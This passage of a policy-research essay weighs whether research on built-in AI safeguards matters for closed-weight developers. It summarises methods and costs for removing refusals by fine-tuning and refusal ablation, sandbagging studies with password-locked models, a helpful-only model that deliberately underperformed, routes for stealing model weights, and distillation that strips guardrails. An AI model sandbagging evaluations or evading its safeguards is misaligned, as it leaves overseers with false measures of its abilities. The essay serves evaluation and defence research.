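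Anthropic offered much less. Its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) introduced fine-tuning for one small model, through Amazon's cloud. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only Anthropic model customers could fine-tune, and in only one of Amazon's regions. That listing was out of date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that new fine-tuning jobs for Claude 3 Haiku ended on 10 March and that Amazon removed the model from that region on 10 September.

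Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. It made fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. Google Cloud is also previewing a form of fine-tuning that scores a model's answers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but announced no fine-tuning for them in its release notes up to 23 November.

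| Provider | Models customers can fine-tune in late 2026 | Who can start a job | Published safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Tests of the finished model in 13 categories |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Current customers for GPT-4o; restricted access for GPT-5 | Scan of training data and test of the finished model, described for GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
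| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers | None among the steps for creating a job, though Google may run checks it does not describe there |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models, such as Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite | Amazon cloud customers | None in the list of supported models |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | None since Claude 3 Haiku | Nobody | Not applicable |

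According to this documentation, ordinary customers cannot fine-tune the most capable closed models, such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. This supports the objection because it suggests a company can sell a leading model without a fine-tuning API. But it is not evidence that companies withdrew fine-tuning services to prevent attacks. OpenAI gave no reason in its notices, and its decision may have been purely commercial.

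Providers that withdraw fine-tuning also give up a heavily used service. According to davevoutila, hundreds of customers have used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud to process trillions of tokens. Google evidently still considers fine-tuning worth offering, and the Flash models its customers can now fine-tune are probably more capable than the models FAR.AI attacked in early 2025. Research on fine-tuning attacks is clearly useful to a provider like Google, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

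The reply about external safeguards is stronger for some harms than for others. A filter will probably detect instructions for a weapon, whoever fine-tuned the model. It is less likely to detect a subtle security flaw in a long program or a slightly wrong dose in medical advice, because each answer looks normal. To catch such problems, a provider needs better tests of the fine-tuned model and a better understanding of how the training data will affect it. Research on fine-tuning supplies both, and neither requires weights that resist tampering.

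The work on attacks and accidental harm is therefore more useful to a closed developer than TAR is, although the part about deliberate attacks becomes less useful as providers withdraw their fine-tuning services. Withdrawal also limits outside researchers, who used OpenAI's API to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and can't run the same experiment on a model that only its developer can fine-tune. Unless developers give researchers special access, as Seger and colleagues proposed, outsiders will have to look for the next effect of this kind in open-weight models.

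## Using weight tampering to test a closed model

A closed developer can run fine-tuning attacks on its own model before customers get access, to find out what the model can do. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Stephen Casper argued that even if customers can only send prompts, a cautious tester should fine-tune the model to estimate how much a clever prompt might get out of it. If he is right, some tampering research is useful to every developer, including those that never publish weights.

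### What prompts can miss

Testing a model only with prompts gives a lower bound on its capabilities, because an untried prompt might draw out more and nobody can try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They recommend tests that are harsher than ordinary use, just as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

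*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines what such a test should look for. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know such a prompt. For translating French words, it is reasonable to tell the model to act as a professional translator, but not to paste in a French dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the missing knowledge.

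Tampering can also lead testers to overestimate what customers can do with prompts, because fine-tuning may teach the model a new ability instead of bringing out a hidden one. The method's value for a closed model therefore depends on how closely its results match those of prompt attacks.

### Tampering compared with prompt attacks

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added the public TAR model, for a total of 65. They attacked every version in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, two disturbed the model's activations, and four changed the weights, either by deleting the least important 15 per cent of them or by fine-tuning. Because the unlearning had not prepared the models for the prompt attacks, these could stand in for attacks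 that a developer has not foreseen.

The table gives the percentage of WMDP's biology questions that some of these models answered correctly. ELM is a method for training a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
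| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

With circuit breaking, the best prompt attack raised the score by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A tester who used only these prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR held up much better against tampering, but the TAR model wrote so poorly that Che and colleagues considered its resistance unremarkable.

For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that the researchers who built the defences could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

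Milder tampering was more useful for telling which versions were vulnerable. Versions that recovered more knowledge after weights were deleted, or after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then used the results of four other attacks on a model to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work. Including tampering among the four improved prediction accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. It did not help predict how well prompt attacks worked on average.

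Fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning within 16 steps, though a few of the attacks in the paper's appendix ran for 25 to 50. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages about harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points. As in Deeb and Roger's experiments, most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. The tests also take little compute. Fine-tuning needed 50 or fewer passes through the model, compared with at least 5,120 for one automated search for effective prompts.

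### How much carries over to large closed models

The figure of 64 out of 65 comes from a narrow sample. All the versions came from one model with 8 billion weights, and most were snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they are not 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently.

Further tests by Che and colleagues gave less clear results. They attacked nine versions of the same Llama model that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight, but they found no clear sign that success at tampering predicted success with prompts. Fine-tuning also did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns of a conversation, so a developer cannot assume that no prompt will do better than a short fine-tuning run. Success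 at tampering on WMDP was also a poor predictor of how the models would do on a different biology test, from the UK AI Security Institute.

A tester who has a model's weights can also send it prompts, so they can find everything a tester with only prompts could find, and possibly more. This part of the argument applies to models of any size. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from large closed models, as FAR.AI showed in 2025 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But those attacks do not show whether fine-tuning can predict which prompts would work on the same models.

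For a closed developer, a failed attack is more informative than a successful one. If thorough fine-tuning can't bring out a dangerous ability, prompts will probably fail too. If fine-tuning succeeds, the developer learns that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, but not whether a customer could get past them. The circuit-breaking model scored 66 per cent after tampering, yet no prompt in the study raised its score above 28 per cent. Casper suggested that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. A model trained with the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested would usually fail to meet that standard, even if it were safe enough for customers who can only send prompts.

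### Models trained to hide an ability

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might have trained it to deceive auditors, much as Volkswagen designed cars to cheat on emissions tests, or the model might have goals that a high score would put at risk. Sandbagging is harder to notice than a refusal because the model appears to lack the ability being tested.

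Researchers know of few natural cases, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights wrote code about as badly as a model with 1 billion unless the prompt included the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password.

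In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

Fine-tuning was less reliable in three situations:

- *Poor examples.* When the examples came from a weaker Llama model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often well below their full ability, however many examples they saw.
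- *No examples.* The researchers also tried rewarding a model for its own correct answers. This usually worked if the model's first attempts were good enough. In mathematics, a model imitating a very weak one found too few correct solutions to learn from.
- *Early locking.* Very small models that learned to hide an ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned it later.

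The need for good examples is a serious problem for the strongest models, because people may be unable to write them for tasks that a model does better than they can. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. A password is also a very simple trigger, and a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might do so in a more complicated way.

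Later studies support the main result. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Adding a fixed vector to the models' activations did not recover them. Le and colleagues instead set the activations along one direction to roughly their level when a model answers honestly. In 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this closed 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between hidden and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

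The method needs only two to five pairs of examples and leaves the weights unchanged. A direction that Le and colleagues found using school science questions also brought out knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark. But the right direction depends on whether a model learned to sandbag from prompts, fine-tuning or rewards, and a tester may not know which. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* still described fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities.

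### The safety gap

Researchers at FAR.AI have proposed a single number for how much a model's safety depends on safeguards that someone could remove. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, first estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of harmful requests the model answers

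The safety gap is the product of a model's accuracy and its compliance after safeguards are removed, minus the same product before. For biology, accuracy is measured on WMDP and compliance on 283 questions about biological weapons. The product is zero if the model always refuses or gets every question wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards in two main ways. They fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests with helpful answers, and they used refusal ablation. This method finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and changes the weights so that the model can no longer use it. It requires no training and hardly affected the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, whereas fine-tuning typically lowered it by 10 to 30 percentage points.

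The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose with size from about 55 to about 85 per cent, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful requests, but without safeguards the models answered up to 95 per cent. The paper's text does not identify which model reached 95 per cent, so the table uses an illustrative rise in compliance from 5 to 95 per cent for both the smallest and largest models.

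| Model | Accuracy | Product before | Product after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With their safeguards on, the two models look about equally harmless, so testing only the released versions would miss most of the increase in danger with size. The measure also understates that increase, because guessing gets a quarter of WMDP's questions right. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, it becomes 40 per cent for the small model and 80 per cent for the large one. The large model's gap is then 0.72, twice the small model's 0.36.

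The product is a rough measure because it combines a model's willingness to answer harmful questions with its knowledge as measured on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if a model is worse at harmful tasks than at exam questions about the same subject. Models also rarely refuse WMDP's questions, so a tester can measure that knowledge without removing any safeguards. Removing safeguards matters more for longer tasks, such as planning an attack, where a refusal leaves the tester with nothing to score.

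### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model on a set of questions about creating biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They did two kinds of fine-tuning, both of which rewarded the model for its answers:

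1. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability.
2. To increase dangerous abilities, they trained the model on biology problems while it could search the web, and on 264 hacking challenges while it could use a computer terminal.

They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. For biology, they used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards.

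The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model failed all the tests that simulated a whole computer network.

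OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers probably underestimated the other open models because they did not fine-tune them, which would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because they had little training data for some skills, used simple tools, and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also warned that a series of releases could become dangerous even if each one added only a little.

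Only part of this work depends on open release. Customers who can only send prompts cannot train a closed model on hacking challenges, so measuring the effect of such training matters mainly for models that outsiders can fine-tune. Removing refusals is also useful for closed models, and OpenAI did it to two of them for this study. It used the helpful-only o3, and it gave o4-mini, whose biology data it had not filtered, the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss. After that training, gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on biology, which is the evidence that filtering gpt-oss's data had little effect.

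### Who uses refusal-free versions of closed models

Anthropic regularly tests versions of Claude without safeguards. In 2026, it used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The model was well below the level needed. The ordinary version refused the task, so testing it would not have measured this ability. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of the later Claude Mythos 5.1. It also judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but probably could not help them make new kinds.

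Anthropic has also tested how much a refusal-free model helps people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But companies can test refusal-free models without human participants, as OpenAI did with o3.

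The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has helped develop the method. Two of its researchers co-wrote the study with Che, and the institute supplied the private attack and the second biology test. That work used an open model, so it is not evidence that the institute fine-tunes closed models in its official tests.

Helpful-only versions can be misleading. Researchers who examined several of Anthropic's found that one still refused many harmful requests. Another sandbagged, deliberately doing badly at arithmetic, more often than the ordinary version when a high score would have interfered with a goal it had been given. A developer that relies on such versions needs to know how to train them well and detect sandbagging, so research on both is useful even without open release.

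Closed developers would probably have adopted fine-tuning as a test even if nobody had published weights. In May 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already planned to use it when testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI didn't publish gpt-oss until over a year later, and Anthropic had no open release to prepare for. Developers have the weights of their own models, and they can make a helpful-only version without any research on attacks by leaving out the refusal training.

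Open weights have helped more in showing when the method can be trusted. Greenblatt and colleagues used open models from DeepSeek, Mistral and others to show that training on poor examples can leave a model's abilities hidden, and Che and colleagues needed access to Llama's weights for their comparison. Developers of closed models could have run the same experiments, but outsiders could not have checked them in the same way. Small models that were already public were enough for this work, as they were for the research on emergent misalignment.

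The objection therefore fails for fine-tuning used to measure what a model can do, since closed developers need such measurements and already pay for them. It is stronger for research on defeating safeguards like TAR, because a developer can test its model before adding the safeguards. An outside auditor may not have that option. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a developer who wanted to hide abilities from auditors could use training that makes fine-tuning backfire. An auditor who received only the finished model would then have trouble telling whether a low score after fine-tuning meant that the model lacked the ability or had been trained to resist fine-tuning.

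## What built-in safeguards are worth after theft or copying

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model without the developer's external safeguards, leaving only the built-in ones. Supporters of research on built-in safeguards can therefore answer the objection by pointing out that any closed model might become open against its developer's will. The strength of this reply depends on how likely theft is, who the thief would be and how hard it would be for that thief to remove the safeguards.

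### How someone could steal the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of how model weights could be stolen. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. An attacker might use an unknown software flaw, bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired, or plant a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. A company that blocks most of these routes can still lose its weights through one it missed.

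Nevo and colleagues divided attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. They estimated each class's chance of completing one useful step of a theft, by each route, against an average technology company with basic security. They gave a criminal syndicate using bribery a 60 to 80 per cent chance, and a lone professional hacker at most 20 per cent. These figures are not the probability of a theft from a leading AI company, because one step may not complete a theft and such companies presumably have better than basic security.

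RAND matches each security level to a class of attacker. Level 3 should stop most criminal groups and dishonest employees. It requires two independent layers of security, a programme for detecting insiders, and software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. Level 4, with four layers, should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the strongest states care about most. It requires eight layers and a completely isolated network for every copy of the weights that is not serving customers. In 2024 the researchers judged level 5 "currently not possible" and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop.

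Level 4 also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building. The weights of leading models fill terabytes, and copying a single terabyte at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Their opinions on defending against the strongest states ranged from level 3 being enough against everyone to no system ever being a serious obstacle.

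### Leaks so far and security in late 2026

Nevo and colleagues knew of one leading model, or two by a looser count, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. They cite Meta's first Llama model, in 2023, and a Mistral model that performed close to GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak in January 2024. Meta had already sent Llama's weights to outside researchers, so that leak did not require a break-in. Weights that a developer shares with nobody are harder to steal, but the developer would be just as unable to recover them after a theft.

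A news search in late 2026 found no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring. According to Nevo and colleagues, advanced hacking operations usually go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A state that stole a model to use it quietly would also have no reason to announce the theft.

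On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic probably would not give up six weeks of such a short lead if it thought its existing security was good enough for the next model. But this is one company's judgement about itself, and other developers may be better or worse protected.

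### What removal would cost each kind of thief

A state would probably steal a model for its general abilities, such as programming, hacking, surveillance and military planning. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic makes the related argument that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. A stolen model that lacked knowledge of virology would still serve most of a state's purposes, and a state that wanted a biological weapon could employ its own virologists. A state might also want the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which a later RAND report calls algorithmic insights and which no safeguard in a model's weights protects.

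A criminal group would probably want money. It could use the model for fraud and hacking, sell copies, or threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. RAND puts disgruntled employees and well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same class as criminal syndicates. A terrorist organisation is the thief most likely to care whether the model lacks biological knowledge, because it may want a weapon and not have the experts to make one.

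Members of the public would not have to steal anything. They would download weights that someone else had leaked, as people did with Llama.

The cost of removing refusals from a large model is now fairly well known. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 paper in which Yong and colleagues stripped the safeguards from Kimi K2.5 with $500 of fine-tuning, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, so it is a better guide to a leading closed model than the small models in most such experiments.

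The cost of restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data is harder to estimate. The $200 estimate covers only the computing for a small model, and suitable training text might cost tens of thousands of dollars. The table assumes a total of $50,000. The budgets are the most that RAND expects each class of attacker to spend on the break-in. They are a rough guide to what that class could afford afterwards.

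| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Removing refusals ($500) | Restoring filtered knowledge ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | 50% of budget | 50 times budget |
| Lone professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 5% | 5 times budget |
| Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 0.05% | 5% |
| State, routine operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 0.005% | 0.5% |
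| State, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 0.00005% | 0.005% |

Anyone with the means to steal the weights from a well-defended company could easily pay to remove either safeguard. The cost is an obstacle only to people who could not have stolen the weights themselves. Many of them could not run the model either, since a model that fills terabytes needs a rack of expensive processors. They would have to use a copy hosted by someone else, who would decide whether to keep the safeguards.

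### Copies that never had the safeguard

A thief may also find a version of the model without the safeguard, because closed developers keep helpful-only versions for testing and may keep the weights from before safety training. RAND lists less secure extra copies among its 38 routes to stealing model weights. It estimates that a routine state operation has a more than 80 per cent chance of exploiting them at a company with basic security, and that a criminal syndicate has a 40 to 60 per cent chance.

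TAR and refusal training protect only the copies that have been through them. Data filtering protects better against theft because the knowledge is missing from every version of the model, including the helpful-only one. Other methods store dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. They appeal to a closed developer mainly because it can keep the complete model for trusted customers, but that is the version a thief would want.

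A developer worried about theft should therefore identify any unprotected versions of its models, and delete or closely guard them, before adding tamper resistance. This costs little and does not make the product worse.

### An example with invented numbers

So far, built-in safeguards seem to do little against a state and matter mainly if the weights spread to people with less money. States are probably also the most likely thieves, since they can use more of the theft routes RAND lists. In written testimony to a U.S. House committee, Mahmood described Chinese companies and state-backed operatives as increasingly aggressive in stealing American AI.

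A calculation can test whether the safeguard's worth really comes from the less likely thieves. Apart from Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open-weight models, all the numbers are invented:

- A state has a 9 per cent chance of stealing the weights. If it does, there is a 2 per cent chance that they spread to the public.
- A criminal group or an insider has a 1 per cent chance of stealing them, but a 90 per cent chance of letting them spread.
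- The model causes 100,000 deaths in the following year if the weights spread, and 10,000 if the thief keeps them.
- The safeguard prevents 10 per cent of the deaths if the weights spread, and 1 per cent if the thief keeps them.

With p for the chance of theft and s for the chance that stolen weights spread, the expected number of deaths prevented is

p × [s × 10% × 100,000 + (1 − s) × 1% × 10,000].

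| Thief | Deaths prevented if weights spread | Deaths prevented if the thief keeps them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Criminal group or insider | 90 | Less than 1 | 90 |
| Both | 108 | 9 | 117 |

The state is nine times as likely to steal the weights, yet it accounts for less than a quarter of the deaths that the safeguard prevents. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

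| Change | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 117 |
| State theft is twice as likely (18%) | 144 |
| Criminal or insider theft is twice as likely (2%) | 207 |
| The state is five times as likely to let the weights spread (10%) | 188 |
| The safeguard prevents 10% of deaths even if the thief keeps the weights | 197 |
| Someone always removes the safeguard before the weights spread | 9 |

The result depends most on whether the copy that spreads still has its safeguard. A group that sells a stolen model to other criminals has an obvious reason to spend $500 on removing its refusals first. Even if the thief doesn't, anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and publish the altered version. Knowledge filtered out of the training data is more likely to stay missing for a while, because a thief who wants a programming tool gains nothing by teaching it virology. It is therefore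 more plausible that data filtering prevents 10 per cent of the deaths, as assumed, than that refusals do, even refusals that take a few hundred extra steps to remove.

In this example, the safeguard would prevent 10 per cent of 100,000 deaths, or 10,000, in an openly released model, and it prevents 117 in the closed model. So v is 117, and the share of the safeguard's worth that depends on release is 10,000 / 10,117, or about 99 per cent.

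Other numbers for the harm would hardly change that share. If a safeguard works as well after a leak as after a release, its worth through leaks is its worth in an open model multiplied by the chance of a leak. That chance is about 1 per cent in the example. If it were 50 per cent, the share would be 67 per cent, and even a certain leak would lower it only to 50 per cent. Theft can push the share below half only if the safeguard also greatly hinders thieves who keep the weights to themselves, which is unlikely given the budgets above.

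Preventing a small share of a large number of deaths can still be worth the money. At Greenblatt's $1 million to $10 million per death, 117 deaths are valued at $117 million to $1.2 billion. Data filtering adds little to the computing cost of training, so on these numbers the danger of theft alone could justify it if legitimate users did not lose too much. TAR would be much harder to justify because it makes the model worse for every customer.

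### Spending the effort on security instead

Without any safeguard, theft would cause about 1,970 expected deaths in the example, of which the safeguard prevents 6 per cent. A security measure would prevent as many deaths if it made every theft 6 per cent less likely, lowering the state's chance of success from 9 to about 8.5 per cent and the criminals' from 1 to 0.94 per cent.

Better security would probably reduce the harm from theft by more than built-in safeguards do. Nevo and colleagues list urgent security measures that AI companies had not fully adopted in 2024, and thought a company could complete most of them in about a year. The measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people use them, watching for dishonest employees and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. They would also help against military use and the loss of a commercial lead, which built-in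 safeguards do not prevent.

Better security also reduces the safeguard's value. Level 3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, who account for most of that value in the example. If Level 3 halved their chance of success, the safeguard would prevent 72 deaths instead of 117.

The case for spending everything on security is weaker when the attackers are the strongest states. The measures for security levels 4 and 5 slow down a company's own researchers. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. After a certain point, more security spending may add very little protection, while filtering the training data remains cheap. Security and data filtering also use different staff, so a company can do both. Nevo and colleagues did not cover plans for limiting the harm after a theft, but they called such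 plans important, and data filtering could be part of one.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy many of a closed model's abilities without getting the weights, by training its own model on the closed model's answers to a large number of prompts. This is called distillation, and it is a normal technique in itself. As Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee in April, Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil companies' models for research.

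The dispute is about companies that distill models on a large scale and against the provider's terms. Just Security, a website on law and national security, traces the complaints to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest known campaign, from 22 April to 5 June.

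On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Z.AI had helped Concordia AI write its framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, often through resellers that hide where requests come from, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment.

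The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had been public since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or some dates may be wrong. The general charge does not depend on this list, since three American developers had already reported distillation campaigns.

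Distillation affects each kind of built-in safeguard differently. It cannot transfer facts that the original model never learned, so if a closed developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, nobody can obtain that biology by distilling the model. Lee and colleagues trained new models on the outputs of unlearned ones, and their results suggest that even knowledge still hidden in the original model's weights mostly does not transfer. But the copier also trains its model on other text, which may contain the same material.

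A copy need not inherit the original model's refusals. The copier can delete them from the answers it collects, or ask only harmless questions. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the abilities that Moonshot took from American models include software engineering and mathematics, which can be copied without dangerous prompts. Yong and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. This is consistent with a copy gaining abilities without the original's refusals, but it does not show that copying caused the difference, because outsiders do not know how much Kimi K2.5 owes to American models or how Moonshot trained it to refuse.

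White House adviser Michael Kratsios also warned in April 2026 that distillation can remove a model's guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He meant guardrails that keep answers politically neutral and truthful, so his warning is little evidence about protections related to weapons.

Some habits pass from one model to another even when the copier tries to remove them. In another paper that Nexairi Mentis summarises, Dang and colleagues distilled a model with an unsafe habit of deleting files, and filtered the training data by keyword. The new model still deleted files 100 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the baseline. In a similar test of another unsafe habit, the rate was 30 to 55 per cent, compared with 0 to 10 per cent for the baseline. Cautious habits might survive in the same way, giving a copied model some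 of the original's safety by accident. The copier could then train them away, as it could any other refusals.

Tamper resistance is the safeguard least likely to carry over to a copy trained on the original model's answers. TAR adjusts a model's weights so that tampering with them through fine-tuning works poorly. The copy has different weights, and training them on the original's ordinary answers would not give them the same resistance.

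External safeguards are useless after a theft, but they still work while someone is distilling a model, because every prompt goes through the developer's servers. If a filter blocks an answer about weapons, the copier cannot train on it. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. None of these measures requires changing the model's weights.

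In 2024 Nevo and colleagues estimated that criminal groups and routine state operations had only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of succeeding at distillation, and warned that this could change very quickly. If the agencies are right, companies have since made distillation central to how they build models. Some of them publish the resulting models, as Moonshot does with Kimi, and the safeguards that matter then are the ones the copier built in.

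## When other developers publish their weights

Moonshot and other open-weight developers are likely to keep publishing models whatever a closed developer in America decides, but the objection depends on the assumption that the weights could stay closed. If these developers keep publishing, research on built-in safeguards addresses a risk that no single developer can remove by withholding its own weights.

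### How far open models are behind

In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

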